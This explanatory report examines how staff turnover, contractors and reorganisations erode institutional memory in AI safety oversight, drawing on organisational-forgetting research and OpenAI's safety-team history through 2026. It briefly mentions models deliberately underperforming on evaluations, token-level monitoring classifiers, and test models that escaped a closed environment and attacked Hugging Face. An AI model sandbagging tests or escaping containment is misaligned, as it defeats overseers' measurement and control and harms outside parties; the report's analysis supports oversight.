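# Staff turnover, contractors and institutional memory in AI safety and oversight

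## Who oversees AI risk and what they need to remember

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to find out what harm a new model could do, through misuse or on its own, and to limit that harm. Governments run institutes and regulators with the same aim, and a few outside organisations test models and check developers' claims about them. This report calls them all the AI risk function, meaning the people and bodies whose job is to find, judge and limit the risks of AI systems.

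Many of these people do not stay long. They change jobs after a few years, their contracts end after months, or their company merges and splits their teams. This matters because much of the work depends on what they have learned, such as why a company set a limit where it did, which test results to distrust, and which contacts will respond. Some of this knowledge is lost when they leave. Turnover, the share of a team's staff who leave in a given period (usually a year), captures only part of the problem because it misses reorganisations that scatter a team without anyone leaving the company.

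### Where the people sit

At an AI developer, safety researchers study how to make models follow human intent and test them for dangerous abilities. Policy teams write the rules on what customers may do with a model, and trust teams enforce them. Companies divide this work differently. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, described "platform safety" teams that define usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violations, and pass what they learn back to the safety researchers.

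Government bodies test AI models, enforce rules, or do both. The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests models. Regulators work from laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act, which has a code of practice for general-purpose models. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices correspond to both laws (OpenAI, 2026). Officials reading such a document need to know the company well enough to notice what has changed since the last one.

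External evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI model or review a developer's safety claims. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best known. More auditors are about to join them. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six US companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

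Contractors are people or firms that work under a contract for services or through an agency rather than as employees. They rate model answers, review conversations that automatic filters have flagged, and attack models to find weaknesses. A contractor may sit beside an employee and do the same work, but they differ in who pays them, when their job ends, and where their notes go afterwards.

Some outside evaluators now also work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would work within OpenAI for four months. Such a team can see far more than one that queries a finished model from outside, but its departure is scheduled from the start.

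### The work around one release

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The order of the work is easiest to follow there. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) names who acts at each step. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the roles and their order are still a good guide to what has to happen.

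Work on a release starts long before the model exists. Staff choose which dangers to track, describe how each could come about, and set thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It limited its framework to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concerns the first model the company has rated Critical, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

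Next, staff run automated evaluations and compile a Capabilities Report with the results and anything odd that might change how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. If the scores are inconclusive, the panel can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

Outside testers usually enter around this point. OpenAI has given them pre-release versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them apply their own methods. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that evaluators have often received the final version only shortly before the public did. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists how much time testers have had. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max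 in November 2025. The UK institute received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. A team cannot learn how to test models in a week, so it has to arrive knowing what to try. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends continuous assessment instead, partly because many risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which a test from outside will not reveal.

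If an OpenAI model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways harm could still happen, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and recommends release, further testing, or stricter conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and may do so without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

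Oversight continues after release. Trust teams look for misuse and close accounts, and if a safeguard does not work as expected, staff have to review whether the protections are still enough. Monitoring also starts earlier than it used to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with research, when staff confine models to sealed test environments, then covers use by the company's own employees and, finally, public release. Constantin reports that for its most capable training runs, OpenAI requires classifiers that check every token (the small unit of text a model reads and writes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, using about 20% extra computing. Someone then has to judge what the alert means, possibly months after the people who designed the test have moved to other work.

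### What there is to remember

Institutional memory is what an organisation still knows and can use after the people who learned it have moved on. A folder that nobody can find, or that none of the remaining staff can interpret, adds little to it. For AI oversight, it helps to separate written records, tacit knowledge, working relationships, and the standing to stop a decision, because a departure damages each one differently.

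Written records are the easiest part of institutional memory to keep, and they can explain why a risk threshold was set where it was. Without that reasoning, a successor may defend a threshold that no longer serves a purpose or relax one that still does. OpenAI set its High threshold for AI self-improvement at the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its framework explains that the company wanted its investments in safety research and security to be well advanced before a model could improve itself without human help. But the threshold is defined relative to what those researchers could do in 2024, and the framework contains no measurement of that baseline. Anyone who applies the threshold now needs other files, or a colleague who was there, to establish the baseline.

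Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot write down fully. Testers rely heavily on it to bring out a model's full ability. A model may score badly because it lacks the skill, but also because the tester prompted it badly, a tool broke partway through, or the model refused or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's written method addresses some of these problems by having testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available "scaffolds", the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. An experienced tester suspects the setup when a score is low, but a new one may follow every instruction and simply record the result. Losing tacit knowledge can therefore produce low scores that look reassuring, which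 makes the loss hard to detect from the reports alone.

People learn whom to call through working relationships. An evaluator with a strange result needs the engineer who can say whether the model was set up correctly. A government tester who runs out of time needs the person at the company who can extend access. A directory can supply their names, but they take a warning seriously because of earlier dealings with the caller. A departure on either side can end these relationships. A government institute could keep all of its staff and still lose its working relationship with a company because its one reliable contact there resigned.

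Standing, meaning who can actually delay a launch, can be seen as a kind of memory, and only part of it is written down. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release but cannot block one. But a head of safety whose past warnings proved right may be able to delay a launch with a single message, because colleagues remember those warnings and the chief executive would find it awkward to overrule her. Her successor inherits her title but not her record, and may need several launches to build his own. If she had agreed to a release on condition that the company add a new monitor by March, the minutes may record the condition, but someone whom others feel obliged to answer still has to ask about it in March.

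### Continuity and independence

Continuity is an oversight body's ability to keep its knowledge, open concerns and commitments when staff change. Independence is the ability to report a risk or object to a decision without being swayed by those who gain from it. People often want both from the same reviewer, and long service affects the two differently.

Someone with eight years at a company knows where the weak tests are and which promises have lapsed. She has probably also made friends in the product teams, and she may hold shares whose value depends on the next launch. Some of the decisions under review will be her own, so criticising a threshold could mean admitting that she set it badly. A newcomer has no past decisions to defend but may not know where to look for problems. For outside organisations, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets three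 conditions: AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions address ownership and money but not familiarity, which builds up more slowly and is harder to write a rule against.

The trade-off does not always hold, however. Long service can support independence when it brings a secure post and a reputation, because a person with both can risk being unpopular. Short service does not guarantee independence either. A contractor hired for four months who hopes for a renewal may lack the knowledge to spot a problem and have little freedom to raise it.

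Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, members of the Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, and the company's leadership may reappoint them. The aim is to keep "continuity of knowledge and experience" while still bringing in fresh views. The arrangement is sensible for continuity but weaker on independence, because a member who wants a second year depends on the same leadership whose launches the group reviews.

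Banks and many other companies deal with this by dividing the job under the three lines model. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' version (IIA, 2020), the business makes the product and manages its risks, a risk function advises and challenges the business, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. The IIA accepts that the risk function is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. Internal audit is more independent, partly because it declines to vouch for work it recently ran. That rule makes continuity harder, since the people who know a control best often cannot audit it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how AI companies could adopt the model, but found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk in any industry. The White House accord has a similar structure. Free Press Journal's *US President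 Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

An organisation chart of this kind sets out who should challenge whom, but not whether those people know enough to do it or have been there long enough to be listened to. Whether turnover weakens oversight, does no harm or even helps probably depends on what leaves with the person. Losing one of five people who can run a difficult test is a nuisance, but if the only person who can run it leaves, the next safety report may be wrong without anyone noticing. Replacing a reviewer who has grown too close to the product could improve oversight. The remedy also depends on what was lost. Better records would help a successor understand a threshold, but would do little for a successor whom nobody yet listens to.

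## How organisations lose knowledge when people leave

When an experienced tester resigns, her employer loses part of what she knew and keeps the rest in files, habits and colleagues' memories. Researchers have studied where organisations keep their knowledge and how quickly it fades. Most of their evidence comes from shipyards, aircraft plants, ambulance crews and shops, so applying it to a team that tests AI models requires some care.

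### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

Walsh and Ungson set out the standard account of organisational memory in 1991. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, a study of how later authors used their work, reports that more than 300 articles have cited it. In their account, an organisation keeps information about its past in five internal places, and other people hold more of it in archives outside the organisation. The table applies their list to an AI safety team.

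| Store | Example in an AI safety team | If one person leaves | If the company dissolves the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A tester's sense of which scores to distrust | Her share goes | Nearly all of it goes or scatters |
| Culture | Stories about past failures, a habit of double-checking | Mostly survives | Survives only where other teams share it |
| Procedures | Test scripts and release checklists | Survive, though the reasons for them may not | Remain on file but may fall out of use |
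| Roles | The expectation that a head of safety comments on every launch | Survives if someone fills the post | Goes, unless another team inherits the role |
| Physical setting | Testers who sit beside the engineers they question | Hardly changes | Goes when people move desks |
| Outside archives | Regulators' files, press reports, former staff | Gains a former employee | Gains several, whom fewer insiders know how to reach |

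A single departure directly removes knowledge only from the first store. The others depend on people too, but less obviously. A checklist still works after the person who wrote it leaves, until a case comes up that she did not foresee and nobody can explain what a particular step was for. A role remains when the person who held it leaves, but a reorganisation may eliminate it.

The outside archives are unusual because they grow when someone leaves. A former head of evaluations still knows why the company chose a threshold, and her successor could call her to ask. But she may work for a competitor by then, or a confidentiality agreement may stop her from discussing it.

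### How fast experience fades

Economists usually describe forgetting with one equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the stock of useful experience an organisation has at the start of period t, and K(t−1) is the stock one period earlier. q(t−1) is the experience it gained during that earlier period. Researchers measure experience in units of output, such as ships launched or emergency calls answered. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that carries over, and it normally lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the organisation loses nothing, and K is everything it has produced. If λ is 0.7, it loses 30% of its old stock every period.

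Suppose a team gains 10 units of experience each quarter and keeps 70% of its existing stock from one quarter to the next (λ = 0.7). The stock grows until the team loses as much each quarter as it gains, which happens at 10/(1 − 0.7), or about 33 units. However old the team is, it can draw on little more experience than it gains in three quarters. If the work then stops for a year, q is zero and the stock falls to 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of its previous level.

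AI safety teams probably face both extremes. They run routine evaluations often, so they keep renewing that experience, but a serious incident may come only once in several years. For knowledge of how to handle one, q is close to zero most of the time, so how much the team retains depends almost entirely on λ.

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers assume that unit cost falls in a regular way as K rises, and then find the value of λ that best fits the production records. The weakness of this method is that anything else that raises costs after a slow period will look like forgetting.

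The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that a yard's recent output predicted its productivity better than its total output to date, which suggests that experience faded quickly. Turnover did not explain the result, which held even after they accounted for the rates at which yards hired and lost workers.

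Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same yards using primary sources from the US National Archives. He could adjust for changes in the mix of ships, which matters because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar design needs more hours for a while even if its workers have forgotten nothing. His estimates of forgetting were "much smaller than previously reported, and may well be zero".

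Research on aircraft has followed a similar course. Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and concluded that forgetting helped explain why the plane's costs did not keep falling. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a challenge from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, the last two of whom had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. Their model included parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes, and it closely tracked the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without any need for organisational forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, using a stand-in for the missing data on shortages, forgetting played a much smaller part than earlier work had suggested.

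The economists also found that costs rose slightly just before and after strikes and soon returned to normal. They took this as a sign that individual workers were a little out of practice but the organisation had lost no knowledge, since supervisors and managers kept the line going. That is a fair reading, but a strike is a poor test of turnover because the workers come back.

So the early estimates of rapid forgetting look doubtful. They also reveal little about the effect of departures, because they treat everyone's experience as interchangeable, including that of people who left long ago. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) avoided this problem by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi, where records show which paramedic attended each call. They measured performance by how long a crew took to get an injured patient to hospital, controlling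 for the type of injury, the location and many other factors. Their main estimates are based on about 140,000 calls between 2001 and 2005.

A company as a whole kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, so only about 25% remained after a year. When David and Brachet separated the paramedics who stayed from those who left, they found that the experience of those who stayed kept about 77% of its value each quarter, while that of former paramedics kept about 37%. They calculated that turnover accounted for about 62% of the forgetting, assuming an average paramedic is replaced by one with no experience. The rest came from fading skills among those who stayed.

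This result also helps to explain why turnover made no difference in the shipyards. A turnover rate is a poor measure of how much knowledge has left. Two companies of the same size that each lose one paramedic have the same turnover rate, even if one loses a veteran and the other a beginner. When David and Brachet added hiring and separation rates to their analysis, as earlier researchers had done, their estimates did not change. The problem is worse in a safety team of six, where one resignation gives the same rate whether the person leaving is the most recent hire or the only one who understands the biology tests.

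The ambulance study is also limited because it measures speed at a fairly standard task, and the time saved was modest. A paramedic with 50% more experience saved roughly 40 seconds on a call that lasted 36 minutes on average. David and Brachet also could not rule out that new paramedics learned as much from their recent calls as experienced ones did. When a veteran left, the company lost the experience that person had built up over earlier years.

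How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of knowledge lost. David and Brachet point out that departures do less harm when technology changes quickly, since much of the leaver's experience would have become obsolete anyway. Poor records make departures more harmful, because newcomers have little to learn from. Both conditions may hold in AI safety. A tester's feel for how to get the best out of last year's model may be nearly useless by now, but her knowledge of why the company rejected an earlier safeguard, or of how its managers react to bad news, goes out of date much more slowly. A single λ for the whole team would hide this difference, and could look harmless while the team loses knowledge it can't quickly regain.

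### Leaving one at a time or all at once

The depreciation model describes average losses, which can mislead when applied to oversight. If a team has 30% yearly turnover and everyone is equally likely to leave, each person has a 70% chance of staying through any given year and about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of staying for three years. About a third of the people who saw a particular incident will therefore still be there three years later.

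Now suppose that five people saw it. If they decide independently whether to leave, the chance that all five have gone after three years is 0.66⁵, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one remains is about 88%. But if they can only leave together, for example because the company will either keep or dissolve the whole team, the chance that anyone remains is 34%, the same as for one person.

In both cases, the company can expect to have an average of 1.7 of the five people left after three years. In the first case, one or two people who remember usually remain, while in the second, either all five remain or nobody does. This difference might not matter much on average for work that depends on the number of workers, such as labelling thousands of conversations. It matters a great deal for memory, because having one person who remembers why a test was unreliable helps far more than adding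 a fifth.

Replacing people who leave widens the gap. Suppose the company replaces everyone who leaves, and any colleague who remains teaches the newcomers about the incident before the year is out. If people leave independently, the team forgets only when all five go in the same year, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The memory then has a better than 99% chance of surviving three years. If the five leave together, nobody is left to teach the newcomers, and the chance is still 34%. Real handovers are much less reliable than this, but the example shows that dissolving a team, unlike a steady trickle of departures, ends the overlap between people who know and people who are learning.

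Hausknecht and Holwerda (2013), in *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?*, made a broader version of this argument. They noted that past research had found no consistent link between a group's overall turnover and its performance. They suggested looking at five other factors, all of which can differ between teams with the same turnover rate: how skilled the leavers are, which positions they held, how their departures are spread over time, how skilled the remaining staff are, and how skilled the newcomers are.

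According to an article on an LSE blog, timing also matters because operations need a minimum number of people at all times. Departures spread over a year may never take a team below that number, but the same departures within a month can, and they also leave those who stay with a sudden increase in work. A small safety team starts close to its minimum. If only two people can run a difficult evaluation and a second person must check every result, one resignation stops the checks.

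The assumption that people leave independently is also the least realistic part of the calculation. People on a safety team often share a manager, a field and worries about their employer, and a competitor that makes one of them an offer may soon approach the others. A cancelled project can lead several to leave at once. The chance that they leave together therefore lies somewhere between the two cases, and nobody can work it out from a yearly turnover figure.

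### What procedures can and cannot hold

Organisations can try to preserve knowledge by putting it into procedures before people leave. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) examines how well this works, using 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. Higher turnover did no measurable harm where managers insisted on the company's standard procedures, but the harm was pronounced where they tolerated deviations.

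One explanation is that a new employee in a disciplined store can follow the same steps as the person she replaced, while employees in a looser store develop their own methods and take them with them when they leave. Ton and Huckman limited their conclusion to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks.

Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, found a similar pattern in less routine work, using information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies between the 2015 and 2021 fiscal years. Turnover among IT staff was associated with project delays, but less so where agencies had standardised their tasks or given central authority to a chief information officer. Both arrangements helped most when staff left by choice or when managers left.

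This is encouraging for the parts of AI oversight that repeat. A government institute that tests a new model every few weeks can standardise how it sets up the software, records the settings and reports failures. A newcomer who follows those steps will avoid many of the errors her predecessor made. Central authority may also help if it means one office knows about every open concern.

The retail and federal results apply less well where the task keeps changing. A procedure written for a model that answers questions may miss the main risks of a model that works on its own for days. Strict discipline could then do harm, because staff would faithfully run the old test and report no problems. Safety teams also lack the feedback that shops and IT projects get. A badly run store loses customers, and a late IT project is visibly late, but a weak evaluation can give an unsafe model the same score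 as a safe one. These results therefore support written procedures for routine testing much more strongly than for deciding what to test next.

### When turnover helps

Some turnover may even improve an organisation. Wynen and colleagues (2019), in *Linking turnover to organizational performance*, followed 30 divisions of a single agency. For tasks with many prescribed standards and rules, they found that performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. This differs slightly from Ton and Huckman, who found that turnover did no harm in disciplined stores but did not report that it helped. The two studies agree that an organisation can absorb more turnover when its rules contain much of the knowledge.

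In 1991, March had used a computer simulation to give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Its world consists of many separate facts, each with one of two possible values. Each member of an organisation has a right belief, a wrong belief or no opinion about each fact. The organisation also has an official view of the same facts, which March called its code. A company might express its code in rules, training and standard practice.

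In each round, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, much as new employees pick up their organisation's views, and the code shifts towards the beliefs of members who are currently more accurate than it is. At first both improve. But members also grow more alike as they absorb the code, and once they all agree with it, the code stops changing and any remaining errors become permanent.

In March's model, turnover breaks this deadlock. A newcomer usually knows less than the person she replaces, but her errors differ from the organisation's. On a few points she is right where the code is wrong, and the code can pick these up before she adopts the house view. A moderate rate of turnover works best, particularly where newcomers would otherwise conform quickly. If the rate is too high, people leave before they have learned much or taught anything. The benefit grows when the world keeps changing,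 because a code that everyone already agrees on cannot adapt.

AI seems to share that last feature. If everyone on a team learned the job by working on chatbots, they may share assumptions that no longer hold for systems that act on their own. A newcomer could notice this sooner.

But the simulation depends on strong assumptions, and AI safety does not meet all of them. The code can learn from well-informed members only if the organisation can tell who they are. The organisation can identify them on questions with quick answers, such as whether a filter blocks a known attack. Estimates of the chance of a rare catastrophe, however, may get no feedback for years, so the organisation could adopt a newcomer's mistake as easily as her insight. Newcomers in March's simulation also bring varied beliefs, whereas AI companies hire from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked for one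 another's employers. A recruit from a competitor may have the same blind spots as the person she replaces.

The simulation also treats knowledge as a list of beliefs that anyone can copy. It leaves out skills that take a year of practice, and the trust that leads an engineer to answer a colleague's messages. Its members leave one at a time and are replaced immediately, so it doesn't cover the sudden loss of a whole team. March's result is a good argument for bringing in new people at a steady pace, but it doesn't support dissolving a team to get fresh ideas.

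### How lessons from serious errors fade

Organisations can also forget things that many of their staff still know. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argued that firms alternate between periods of learning and forgetting. After a serious error, a firm focuses more on safety and less on other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. Because it still has those aims, its focus eventually shifts back to them.

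*After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, firms ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles about the results. The lesson began to fade as the press and the public turned to other things and success in preventing another failure gave firms a false sense of security. New products and cost cuts came to seem more urgent.

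On the 30th anniversary of the Challenger space shuttle explosion, UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) gave NASA and the oil company BP as examples of organisations that have repeatedly made the same mistakes. Bank lending seems to go through a similar cycle, as memories of the last round of losses fade.

Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists staff turnover as one cause of repeated safety mistakes, alongside reorganisation, changes of leadership and the complacency that grows during a long spell without incidents. Complacency could affect even a firm that had kept every employee. People may remember an accident and still decide, after five quiet years, that the precautions it led to are too burdensome. Better records would not prevent that, because people still have the information but give it less weight against a launch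 date.

Drug companies have some advantages over AI developers here. They have long experience of harmful side effects, and outsiders can often trace an injury to a particular product. An AI developer may have had only one or two serious incidents of a given kind, or none, and it releases new models far more often than a drug company releases new drugs. Each uneventful release can look like evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary, even when the safeguard is what prevented an incident. The company can also argue, sometimes correctly, that an incident with an old model is irrelevant to the new one.

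Turnover makes this kind of forgetting easier. Someone who spent a weekend containing a dangerous failure knows why the extra monitoring exists without looking it up, and is likely to object if a manager proposes removing it, while someone who joined later mainly sees the delay and the computing bill. If 30% of staff leave each year and all are replaced, about two thirds of the staff three years after the incident will have joined since it happened.

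## How long safety leaders and teams at AI labs have lasted

Those calculations assumed that 30% of staff leave each year. AI developers rarely publish the actual rate for their safety teams, so outsiders have to estimate it from news reports, LinkedIn profiles and former staff's accounts. OpenAI's teams are the easiest to follow because journalists have written so much about them. This coverage doesn't mean the company is typical, or worse than developers that attract less attention.

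### OpenAI's safety teams and their heads

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI had at least five teams working on the risks or social effects of its models. Superalignment studied how to control AI far more capable than people. AGI Readiness dealt with whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Preparedness assessed whether a model could cause catastrophic harm. Mission Alignment promoted the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Safety Systems worked on a wide range of issues, including how OpenAI's models behaved and tests for dangerous abilities.

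| Team | Life of the team | Head | Time in post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 (about 10 months) | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | About 10 months | Both left OpenAI |
| AGI Readiness | Start unclear; ended October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Unclear | Left OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Late 2023 onwards; OpenAI denies that it ended in July 2026 | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 (7 to 9 months) | Moved to research on reasoning |
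| | | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to late March 2025 (about 8 months) | Moved to a healthcare team |
| | | **Gap: no named head** | Late March 2025 to early February 2026 (about 10 months) | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
| | | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 (5 to 6 months) | Moved to work on self-improving AI |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 (about 16 months) | Joshua Achiam | About 16 months | Became chief futurist, then left OpenAI in July 2026 |
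| Safety Systems | Start unclear; still operating in August 2026 | Lilian Weng | Start unclear; left November 2024 | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| | | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 (about 20 months) | Left OpenAI |
| | | Saachi Jain | From July 2026, at first as interim head | In post in August 2026 |

Superalignment came to the most abrupt end. Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, according to Hetzner (2024) in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. OpenAI almost immediately dissolved the team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power. This is close to the case in which a whole group leaves together, except that some members found similar work elsewhere in the company. AGI Readiness ended in much the same way five months later, when Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded his team and absorbed it into others, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from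 OpenAI*.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is harder to classify. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission, whereas Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, treats it as the company's alignment research unit. Platformer's description seems more accurate, since OpenAI still had a head of alignment that summer. A spokesperson told Ropek that the members were doing similar work in other teams and attributed the disbanding to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

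OpenAI's Preparedness team has had the most leadership changes. The company said Mądry was moving to a bigger role in research, but a person who saw the announcement told the news site The Information that the new job looked less prominent. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, reported that his successor, Candela, had also stepped down. Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, because he wanted to return to hands-on work after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

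In late December the company advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year plus equity. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) named Mądry as the previous head and did not mention Candela, who had led the team for eight months. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post in early February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. By then the team had gone about ten months without a named head, nearly a third of the time between its creation and July 2026.

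Candela helped prepare the second version of the Preparedness Framework but gave up the post about three weeks before OpenAI published it. Nobody held his title during the first ten months of the new rules, and Scandinaro inherited thresholds he had no part in setting.

The seven former heads in the table whose dates are known had a median tenure of about ten months. Heidecke lasted longest, at about 20 months if he took over when Weng left in November 2024, though *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) gives his tenure as two years. The team he led, Safety Systems, has been the most stable. It has kept its name under three heads, and the second and third already worked at OpenAI when they took over.

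Several of these people had worked at OpenAI for longer than they held their safety posts. Heidecke had been there since 2021, Brundage for more than six years and Achiam for nine. The usual benchmarks for tenure measure time with an employer. Pin's *Employee Tenure by Funding Stage* (2026) cites a median of 4.1 years for the whole US economy and roughly two years for start-ups, so several of them stayed a long time by that standard. OpenAI often gave safety posts to people who knew the company well, but it changed the posts, or the people in them, every year or so.

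Of the nine former heads in the table, five left the company when their post ended and four moved to other jobs inside it. A turnover rate would not include those four moves, although after each one the team had a new head, had no head or no longer existed.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board. Obsolete named five staff among the committee's original members, in addition to the chief executive, Sam Altman. Eleven months later, only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still held the same or similar roles.

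### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under its research organisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by Zeff, a reporter at *Wired*, that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, with Jain under her as interim head of safety systems. Heidecke told staff that he was leaving after the reorganisation, in the same week that Achiam announced his exit. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews releases, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

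Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which he said had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told *Wired* that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

That is a sensible reason for bringing the two groups closer. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a safety team that first sees it at the end can do little except approve or delay it. But short release cycles also increase the pressure to approve, and the new head of safety reports to someone who reports to the executive in charge of research. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, aidatumpoint thought this reporting chain mattered more than the number of leaders who had left.

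One generous explanation, according to Gizmodo, is that the industry is young and the points at which a company needs safety checks keep moving as it works out how to build its products. Gizmodo also noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster. But by Stan's count, the merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

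### The dispute over Preparedness

When Heidecke's exit became public, Engadget noted in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness, but about three weeks later the company no longer had one.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI divided the team's work among existing groups, with different teams responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed an event of the kind Preparedness existed to anticipate: models under test had escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share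 AI models.

OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the original account and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the post. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added OpenAI's denial the same day, and the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

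Both sides agree that Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness, though he remains at OpenAI and works on the implications of AI that improves itself. They also agree that different people now lead the work on different types of risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides dispute whether those leaders and their staff still make up a team, and an outsider can't settle that without knowing whether the leaders and staff meet, share results and compare risks across subjects.

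Who these people report to matters more than their titles. The Next Web took the *Financial Times* account to mean that senior staff inside the product teams now made the decisions. According to OpenAI's statement, they all report to Jain. Both could be true if, for example, a biologist works alongside the engineers who build a model but reports to the head of safety.

The arrangement also partly resembles the one OpenAI described in April 2025, when Candela had gone and several teams shared the work. Those teams were divided by function (capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations) rather than by type of risk. The company advertised for a single head in late December and filled the post in early February. He held it for less than half a year before OpenAI gave each type of risk its own leader. Neither structure lasted long enough for anyone to learn much about how well it worked.

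### Embedded staff or a separate team

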